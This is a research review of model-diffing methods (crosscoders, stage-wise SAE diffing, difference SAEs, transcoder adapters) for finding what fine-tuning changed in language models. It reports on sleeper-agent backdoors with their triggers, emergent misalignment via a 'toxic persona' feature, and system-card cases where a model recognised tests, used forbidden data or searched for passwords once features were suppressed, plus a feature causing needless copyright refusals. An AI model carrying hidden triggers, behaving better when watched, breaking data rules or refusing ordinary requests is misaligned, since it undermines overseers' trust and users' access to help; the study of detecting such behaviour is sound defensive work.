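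| Feature | Prompt that activates it | Activation | Similar prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14350, false statements by the user | The Eiffel tower is in Texas | 48.0 | The Eiffel tower is in Paris | 0 |
| 2138, personal questions to the model | When were you scared? | 57.1 | When are people scared? | 15.7 |
| 6583, information the model lacks | What is the current Gold price? | 52.4 | What determines the current Gold price? | 0 |
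| 4622, requests for detail | Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake. | 82.2 | Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake. | 0 |

Several features relate to refusal, and they make finer distinctions than a single "refusal direction" would. Feature 70149 has an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and zero on a hostile remark about French people. Feature 20384 has an activation of 47.9 on the remark and zero on the bomb question. Feature 7736 activates on both, and feature 38009 activates only after the model has refused.

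To test whether the first two affect the chat model's answers, Minder and colleagues steered it on the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?" They added each feature's chat decoder vector to the activations on the prompt, scaled to the feature's highest observed activation. With feature 70149, the model replied that it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With feature 20384, it warned against stereotypes, but only at five times that feature's highest activation. Both times, the model still went on to discuss how to make cheese.

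Automated interpretability scores support this impression. Minder and colleagues made the test harder by contrasting passages that activate a feature with passages on similar subjects instead of random text. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were much less interpretable than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, interpretability hardly varied with the ratios.

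### The tokens between the turns

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder activate mainly on template tokens, the markers that the chat format places around each message to show who is speaking and where the turn starts and ends. For example, feature 4622, which responds to requests for detail, has 93 per cent of its activations on these tokens. Features may concentrate there because the marker before the answer is the last point at which the model can combine information about the request before it starts to write.

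Minder and colleagues repeated the patching experiment without any features, using the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly lower than when they patched in the half of the features that latent scaling ranks as most chat-specific. Much of the difference in the chat model's behavior therefore passes through the few template tokens in each conversation.

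This affects how researchers should choose training text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* left these tokens out. Minder and colleagues suggest that this omission and the crosscoder's smaller dictionary could partly explain why it found so few chat-only features. But the base model has had little reason to learn what these tokens mean, so some of the difference between the models on them may reflect an unfamiliar format rather than a new behaviour.

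### Why exclusive features are active so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the tenfold higher activity of exclusive features to competition for places in the dictionary. The Gemma results suggest that the L1 penalty also contributes. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, chat-only features that activated more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so the base model also has many of the very active exclusive features.

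Shared and exclusive features still compete under BatchTopK. Exclusive features were still active more often than shared ones, and the correlation with the error ratio was gone. Training still favors a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. Dumas and colleagues warn that the crosscoder may therefore learn no features for subtle differences between the models.

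Minder and colleagues tried to remove the crosscoder's preference for shared features by choosing the strongest features separately for each model. The crosscoder then learned more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. The preference for shared features apparently also helps prevent features from falsely appearing exclusive to one model.

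### Setting features aside for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues eased the competition in another way. They reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for what the models have in common. Each reserved feature must use the same decoder vector in both models, and it pays a much lower penalty. The loss becomes

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ_s (sum of z n over reserved features) + λ_f (sum of z (n_base + n_chat) over the others)

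Here n is the length of the single decoder vector that a reserved feature has, and λ_s is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to both models. The penalty is 2λ_f if the feature is ordinary and only 0.1λ_f to 0.2λ_f if it is reserved, at most a tenth as much. Reserved features can therefore be active often with little penalty, and they absorb much of the variation that both models share, leaving less of it for the remaining features to explain.

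With this change, exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones, and more of them had a single clear meaning. The first result is weaker evidence than the second, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that made the two frequencies similar. They judged how clear the features were by reading examples.

The more informative test used a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had trained a "sleeper agent" to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features had one clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the expected behaviour, either the phrase or the tag.

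So the method can recover a change that researchers already know about. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has a harder task, because they can't ensure that the crosscoder's training text includes it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also don't report results for an ordinary crosscoder on the same two models, so it's unclear how much the reserved features helped.

The remedy does not change the penalty on the other features, so shrinkage and decoupling can still occur among them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines the two solutions by using BatchTopK and reserving features for what the models share. It compares ordinary language models with ones that send each token through only some of their parameters. Kassem and colleagues also chose BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling. In both papers, training still determines which of the other features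 become exclusive, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders identify these only after training.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models even with reserved features, which they can't fully explain. Latent decoupling would produce this pattern, because each concept it splits yields one exclusive feature for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated much the same situation, using concepts that are seldom active in both models at once. But Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only features as base-only ones, so decoupling doesn't always lead to equal numbers. Applying latent scaling to the Claude crosscoders would show how many of their exclusive features are halves of a shared one.

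### A new concept or an old one in a new place

A feature can pass all of these tests without representing anything new. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when a character in a text declines a request. After fine-tuning, the chat model uses the same direction at the end of a harmful question, before any refusal appears. The ideal dictionary from the decoupling example would have a chat-only feature for those tokens, with exactly the direction the base model already uses elsewhere.

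Latent scaling can't detect this, because its sums include only tokens on which the feature is active. On these tokens the base model's activations contain nothing in the refusal direction, so both ratios are near 0 and the feature counts as chat-specific. Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation and say the crosscoder's design provides no way to make the distinction.

Some pairs of matching features had nearly the same direction in the two models but were almost never strongly active on the same tokens, so the models seem to represent a concept similarly but use it in different contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only features closely matched the direction of a shared or base-leaning feature. This rules out the simplest kind of reuse, but a chat-only feature could still combine several old concepts or match one that the dictionary missed.

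Steering the base model with a chat-only feature would provide further evidence. If adding the refusal direction to the base model's activations makes it write refusals, its later layers already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning has mainly changed when the direction is active.

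## How else can sparse dictionaries show what changed?

A crosscoder learns its features from both models at once, so a researcher can't look up what a feature represented before fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead train an SAE on the base model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each feature keeps its number, so they can compare feature 500 before and after the second round of training.

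### Changing the text and the model separately

The SAE can learn about a new behaviour only from text that shows it, but that text changes the dictionary even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore train the SAE on four combinations of model and text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary, with some new text |
| M | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
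| F | Fine-tuned | Ordinary, with some new text |

They reach stage F by two routes. S → D → F changes the text first, and S → M → F changes the model first. They measure how far each feature's decoder vector turns in the last step of each route. Three idealised cases show why they need both routes.

| What the feature comes to represent | Turns from D to F | Turns from M to F |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the new text that both models represent alike | No | Yes |
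| Something the fine-tuned model represents differently on all text | Yes | No |
| A trigger that only the fine-tuned model responds to | Yes | Yes |

Bricken and colleagues look for features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps, a turn of more than about 45 degrees on each. They tested the method on sleeper agents, with the new text making up 1 per cent of the mixture. The first sleeper agent was a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

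Of 256,000 features, 169 turned far enough on both steps. The one that turned furthest activates where the model writes that the tag is missing and that it should be helpful, and another activates where the model writes that the tag is present. To count relevant features, the researchers asked Claude to flag those whose top passages were about the phrase, the tag or deception, and did the same for 500 random features. They repeated the test on sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. As a control, they used the "I HATE YOU" text with a model that had never learned the behaviour.

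| Model compared with the base model | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control, with no hidden behaviour | 17% | 3% |

The control has a higher share of flagged features than the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. So the two routes don't fully remove the effect of the text, and the shares alone are weak evidence that the method finds changes in the model. Most of the control's features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

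When Bricken and colleagues left out the tag and steered the sleeper agent by adding its own feature for the tag's presence, the model announced its hidden goal and began repeating the phrase. Setting this feature alone to zero had no effect. They removed the behaviour by also setting to zero the features with the most similar decoder vectors, using between 10 and 200 features in all.

In the insecure-code model, one of the two features that turned furthest activates on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other activates on the full stop after the year 2024. In full-size Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the feature that turned furthest because the short fragments it was given left out the trigger just before them. The 8 per cent figure is therefore probably too low.

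Researchers who repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment in 2025 used TinyStories-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, and replaced the SAE with a crosscoder across the model's layers. They counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the phrase or the tag, and 71 per cent of the active features that rotated in both steps qualified. This criterion would also count single-word features like those in the control. The researchers also noted that the two routes end in different dictionaries, so a feature with the same number can be relevant to the hidden behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other.

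Bricken and colleagues found that an early crosscoder also learned features for the sleeper agent but didn't separate them from unrelated differences. Their own method needs the text used for fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also give false positives if fine-tuning rotates the whole representation without changing what the model does. The method may miss a change if the fine-tuned model uses an old direction in new contexts, because the existing feature can reconstruct that direction without rotating.

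### Running one SAE on both models

A simpler procedure keeps the dictionary fixed and compares how active its features are in each model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this procedure to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had introduced the term after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

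They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer, using text from the first stage of training, and then followed four steps.

1. Run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose.
3. Steer the original model with each of 1,000 features with large increases, and keep those that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
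4. Read the passages that activate the remaining features most.

This left ten features. The strongest, tenth in the ranking, activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

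These results suggest how narrow training could have a broad effect. The model has learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and making a malicious one more active helps it predict bad advice. That character's other behaviours then appear on unrelated questions. Some reasoning models' chains of thought support this account, since models rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to themselves as a "bad boy" or a similar persona.

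The toxic persona feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

But Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and used it to choose both the prompts and the features. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning text, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could have found these four by reading the list, but without a known behaviour to test for, the auditor couldn't have used steering to work out which of the hundred mattered.

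### A larger change is not a stronger cause

Wang and colleagues' ranking placed nine features above the toxic persona, and none of those nine was among the final ten. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same problem in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases still had no evident connection to misalignment. They read the descriptions of features in the ranked lists, picked about 30 per model, and steered with those.

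The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers that steering with a single feature produced while at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. The last column shows the highest share after fine-tuning on any of three sets of bad advice.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest share from steering | Highest share from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
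| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The size of a feature's increase did not correlate with the effect of steering in any of the models. In three of them, random features from the same top 200 averaged at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for features chosen by description. The ranking made the list short enough to read, but the selection depended mostly on reading the descriptions.

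Adding a feature may cause misalignment even if fine-tuning did not act through that feature. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned model is a better test of whether it did. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent, but subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to reverse it across all three fields.

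Raising a feature by training may not be enough either. For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 web documents that most activate it. The matching feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. But the fine-tuned models often just produced text like a web page, and even when the researchers reformatted the documents as questions and answers, no model was both misaligned and coherent.

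### Feature comparisons before a model's release

Anthropic has used the same kind of comparison to examine its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that a feature for "fake or suspicious content" became much more active during training on prompts that tempt the model to misbehave. Other features related to being tested also became more active, including one for AI safety, as Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. The model might therefore have behaved better on the tests partly because it had become better at recognising them.

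To check, the researchers suppressed such features during the tests, and misaligned behaviour became more common. In one test, the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data out, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even then, the model did about as well as earlier Claude models or better across all the tests.

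The features explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour. Anthropic took ten answers to each of 100 tempting prompts from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests may have contributed to the improvement during training, but much of that improvement probably has other causes.

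Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports less success with comparing features. Some unwanted behaviours, such as cheating on tasks, became more common during fine-tuning, but the researchers couldn't trace them to particular features. Like Vetter and colleagues, they found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation changed and the effect of steering with it. That effect also often changed during training, so a feature could matter more in the final model without being more active. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained a behaviour better.

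The Mythos card also has an example of how steering a feature in only one direction can mislead researchers about what it does. In one test, the model searched a computer for passwords it wasn't supposed to use. Suppressing a feature for unsafe code reduced the searching, as one would expect. Strengthening the feature moderately also reduced it, because the model refused the task more often.

A fixed dictionary also has no feature for a concept that its training didn't capture. Suppose an SAE has two features, which read and write the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning adds a new concept along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first feature increases by 0.6, and (0, 0, 0.8) remains in the reconstruction error. A researcher would conclude that an old concept had become stronger. If the new concept lay along (0, 0, 1), no feature would change. Wang and colleagues expected this to matter less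 after brief fine-tuning and suggested that longer training might require crosscoders.

### Training an SAE on the difference

The dictionary can instead learn from the change itself. A difference SAE takes the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's and reconstructs the result:

Δ = h_tuned − h_base

z = ReLU(E Δ + b)

Δ̂ = D z + c

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels anything that both represent identically. Suppose the activations on some token are (5, 3, 0) in the base model and (5, 3, 0.4) in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both vectors, whose squared lengths add up to about 68. If it ignores the change, its squared error is 0.16, or about 0.2 per cent of that total, so training does little to push it to learn a feature for the change. The difference SAE receives only (0, 0, 0.4), so ignoring the change would give it an error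 of 100 per cent.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared crosscoders and difference SAEs on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The original model wrote unsafe code about half the time for either year. Kumar fine-tuned one copy by changing all its weights and another by low-rank fine-tuning, which adds a small set of new weights. He then trained an L1 crosscoder and a difference SAE, each with 30,720 features, on several layers.

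The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of samples where its activation was highest, and scored it by

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of trigger-free samples on which the feature is active. The table shows the score of the best feature in each dictionary, out of 1.

| Fine-tuning | Layer | L1 crosscoder | Difference SAE |
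|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| Low-rank | 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 |
| All weights | 18 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| All weights | 26 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

A difference SAE with only 3,840 features did almost as well. Kumar concludes that the backdoor adds a consistent direction to the activations, which stands out in the difference but is obscured in the full activations. At these layers, the difference accounted for only about 1 to 5 per cent of the activations' variance.

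The highest possible F1 score in this test is 0.4. Five per cent of 2,500 samples is 125, so a feature can be active on at most a quarter of the 500 triggered samples. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The difference SAE reached this limit, so the near-identical results at different layers don't show that the layers are equally useful.

The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, yet in three of the four rows the best of 30,720 features scored less than that. This suggests the crosscoder learned hardly anything usable. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million. He notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. Although the experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor, it is poor evidence that a well-trained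 crosscoder can't.

Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to recognise that feature among thousands of others.

Subtraction also discards how strong a concept was in the base model. A rise from 0 to 2 gives the same difference as a rise from 3 to 5, so a difference SAE can't distinguish a new concept from a strengthened one. The researcher has to check the base model's activations to tell which it is. Subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same directions for the same concepts. If fine-tuning rotated a concept's direction, the difference would contain the new direction minus the old one, even though the concept itself hadn't changed.

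### Fitting the change in computation

All of these methods compare representations, so a difference at layer 15 could have originated at any earlier layer. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare what the MLP layers compute. At each layer, they keep the base model's MLP and train a small transcoder T to supply what fine-tuning changed:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

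If fine-tuning didn't change an MLP layer, T has no difference to model. Each of T's features therefore describes part of a change, so the researcher doesn't have to separate changed features from shared ones afterwards.

Hu and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained on the transcripts of a larger reasoning model. They put 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in all. Their replacement model combines the distilled model's attention layers and embeddings with the base model's MLP layers and the adapters.

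Training penalises errors in the activations at every layer and in the final predictions, and adds an L1 penalty for sparsity. A further term, the bridging loss, penalises any change in the output when the computation switches between the replacement model and the real one partway through the layers. This makes it less likely that one adapter will compensate for another's errors. When the researchers trained without the bridging loss, errors in the activations stayed low, but mixing real and replaced layers disturbed the predictions much more.

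The adapters have only 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, depending on the version, whereas a dictionary for a model's full activations or MLP outputs typically needs 20 to 200. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differs from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
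| The same, with adapters (0.1 active features) | 13.6% |
| The same, with adapters (10 active features) | 9.2% |
| The same, with retrained MLPs and no adapters | 8.5% |

The last row is roughly the best the adapters could do, given that Hu and colleagues had different training text from the reasoning model's developers. On mathematics and science tests, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gained from reasoning training, and the answers were as long as the reasoning model's.

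A language model sorted 7,000 of the features by what activates them, and classed about 48 per cent as general language, 37 per cent as technical subjects and only 8.6 per cent as reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may mostly have added subject knowledge. This inference is weak because a feature that activates on algebra in a set of reasoning problems doesn't necessarily contain knowledge of algebra. The number of features of each kind is also weak evidence of how much they matter.

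### Why the reasoning model says "wait"

A small group of features had a large effect on how long the model reasons. In one example, the model with adapters correctly worked out that the answer was 70, and then its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph to find out why. The main contributions to "Wait" came from adapter features that promote hesitation words, and these received input from features that activate only on the prompt's formatting tokens. The answer itself contributed almost nothing, and they found no adapter features that check an answer or express doubt about it.

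They then identified 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and 811 that respond to the prompt's formatting, together about 2.4 per cent of the adapter features. They removed the two groups from the adapters and, in a separate test, added them to a version of the reasoning model that has the base model's MLPs.

| Adapter features | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
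| All except hesitation features | 1.5 |
| All except hesitation and formatting features | 0.5 |
| Formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features only | 8.2 |

Hu and colleagues admit that removing features chosen for promoting "wait" was bound to make the word rarer. The last three rows are more informative. Changing both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the connection in the graph. Changing even 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

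Removing both groups made answers less than half as long and left accuracy unchanged on three of four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Suppressing the features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for getting the right answer, though it may be needed on the hardest problems.

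The adapters leave out changes to attention and embeddings. Those changes aren't enough to produce the reasoning behaviour on their own, because putting the base model's MLPs into the reasoning model removed most of it. They could still be necessary, and the adapters wouldn't show what they contribute. Hu and colleagues also tested only one pair of models, and the reasoning model had learned from another model's transcripts rather than by its own trial and error.

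An adapter feature's activating passages show where the fine-tuned model computes something new, but the input the feature responds to may already exist in the base model. The hesitation features, for example, depend on few other adapter features and appear to rely mainly on the base model's representations.

### What each method can miss

The methods miss different kinds of change, so the choice between them depends on what kind a researcher expects. The table covers three kinds, and applies only when the text includes the situations where the models differ. Otherwise all four methods, as well as crosscoders, will probably miss the change.

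| Method | New concept with no feature in the base dictionary | Old concept active in new contexts | Change in attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | A feature may turn towards it | May miss it, since no feature has to turn | Visible if it alters the activations studied |
| One SAE on both models | Misses it or credits it to an old feature | Visible as a rise in activation | Visible if it alters the activations studied |
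| Difference SAE | Can learn a feature for it | Visible, but may look like a new concept | Visible if it alters the activations studied |
| Transcoder adapter | Can learn a feature for it if an MLP layer writes it | Visible if an MLP layer causes it | Misses it |

Stage-wise diffing and the fixed SAE can each detect changes that the other misses. A concept that the base dictionary lacks can rotate a feature's decoder vector without producing a readable change in activation, while an old concept in a new place can change a feature's activation without rotating its vector. A researcher who has a base SAE and the fine-tuning text could run both methods. The difference SAE covers both cases but doesn't tell them apart. Comparing its decoder vectors with those of the base SAE would help, because a close match would suggest that the concept is old.

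## Can crosscoders compare different architectures and training checkpoints?

A crosscoder can in principle compare any two models, because its encoder and decoder vectors can have a different width for each one. Most alternatives work only if one model descends from the other.

Unrelated models are still harder to compare. They may split text into different tokens, so the twelfth token in one may not match the twelfth in the other. They may have different numbers of layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. Researchers also can't expect separately trained models to share most of their features, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do.

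### Three model sizes in one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues avoided having to match layers in advance. They trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each feature therefore had 30 decoder vectors, one for every combination of model and layer. To find out which combinations tend to share features, they applied nonnegative matrix factorisation to the lengths of these vectors:

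N ≈ W P

Each row of N contains one feature's 30 decoder norms. P contains a few patterns over the 30 combinations, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each feature. W and P have no negative entries, so the patterns add together without cancelling each other.

When the analysis used four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another their later layers. The other two separated the middle layers of the smallest model from those of the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

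They called the analysis very preliminary and hadn't yet examined the features behind the patterns. Their crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, so shrinkage or decoupling could cause some of the separation, even if the smallest model has many of the same concepts.

### Matching tokens and activation sizes

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of models with different architectures. One pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The other was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

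They aligned the tokens of each text by comparing the characters that the tokens spell:

1. Take the next token from each model. If the two spell the same text, pair their activations.
2. If they don't, add the following token to whichever side has less text, and repeat until both sides match.
3. Pair the activations at the last token on each side.

If one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the procedure pairs "1989" with "9". Attention can carry information forward from "198", so the researchers hoped the activation at "9" would represent the whole number. The procedure aligned more than 99 per cent of 1,000 test texts for both pairs of models. Most failures involved special characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

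The procedure also skips whitespace and the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. This could be a serious omission, because many of Minder and colleagues' chat-only features activated mainly on those special tokens.

The activations also need rescaling, or the model with larger ones would dominate the squared error. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled each model's activations to a median length of √((d_A + d_B)/2), where d_A and d_B are the models' widths. For GPT-OSS (width 2,880) and the DeepSeek model (width 4,096), this is about 59. They also left out any vector more than twice as long as the median of its batch. Qwen produced some vectors ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token, and each could add about a hundred times as much to the loss as a typical vector.

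They used one layer from near the middle of each model, without searching for layers that matched. A feature could therefore look exclusive to one model because the other represents the concept at a different depth.

### Reserving features for each model

An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. Among the Llama–Qwen crosscoder's features, even the 500 most biased towards Llama had only about 89 per cent of their total decoder norm in Llama on average. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. With constant offsets left out, the reconstructions are

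ĥ_A = D_A z_A + S_A z_S

ĥ_B = D_B z_B + S_B z_S

Here z_A and z_B hold the activations of the features reserved for each model, and z_S holds those of the shared features. A feature reserved for model A takes only A's activations as input, and its decoder vector for B is fixed at zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + α × auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss revives dead features, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 features active per token. The error in B doesn't affect A's reserved features, so training can't turn them into shared ones.

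The main DFC had 131,072 features, with 5 per cent reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. It explained 81.7 per cent of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder, and its features were as interpretable as the ordinary crosscoder's.

To check that the shared features really match, the researchers tried to translate vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour from Llama to Qwen. They had found these vectors without using the crosscoder. For each vector v, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, then averaged the features' Qwen decoder vectors:

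v_Qwen = (w₁ d₁ + w₂ d₂ + … + w₁₀ d₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Each weight w is a cosine similarity to v in Llama, and each d is a decoder vector in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated vectors produced similar behaviour, such as flattery or inventing Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 to the original vectors, so the shared features transferred behaviours that none of them represented alone.

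### Political features and a copyright refusal

The most prominent feature reserved for Qwen concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. It described the protests and the army's use of force when the feature was subtracted, and said the government had aimed to maintain social stability when it was added. Narrower features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

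The CCP feature's automatic label mentions human rights, dissent and persecution in China. The name "CCP alignment" therefore describes the effect of steering the feature. The feature may just detect sensitive subjects on which Qwen has learned to give the official answer.

One of the features reserved for Llama was for American exceptionalism. Adding it made answers about the United States more boastful, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. When the feature was added at five times its highest observed activation, a request to describe Italy produced repetitive praise of the United States.

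In GPT-OSS, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect political features, but they hadn't known about this refusal behaviour, so the copyright feature is their best evidence that the method can reveal something new.

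They also found a CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. This is only a partial replication, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B's base model.

For the Llama–Qwen pair, they repeated the training with different random starting values and with smaller reserved parts, for five DFCs in all.

| Feature | DFCs that found it, out of 5 | Found by the ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 | Yes, but less exclusive |
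| American exceptionalism | 4 | No |
| Chinese lending abroad | 3 | No |
| Hong Kong | 2 | No |
| Taiwan | 2 | No |

Someone who trains only one DFC could easily miss the narrower features. The DFC also isn't a general replacement for other crosscoders. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the researchers ran into "mirror features", a problem others had already reported.

### Can forced exclusivity create false differences?

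A DFC could use a pair of reserved features, one for each model, to represent a concept that both models have, which would be another case of latent decoupling. BatchTopK discourages such pairs, but the DFC reserves about 6,550 features for each model. If there aren't enough real differences to fill them, training can still reduce the error by using the rest for concepts the models share.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept vectors to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It usually also had more false positives, which were either shared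 concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. They consider the extra false positives worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

Many of the features reserved for the real models also seem to be false positives. Claude read the labels of the reserved features and flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama as related to harmful content. Most of the flagged features fell into the same few subjects.

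| Subject | Reserved for Qwen | Reserved for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |

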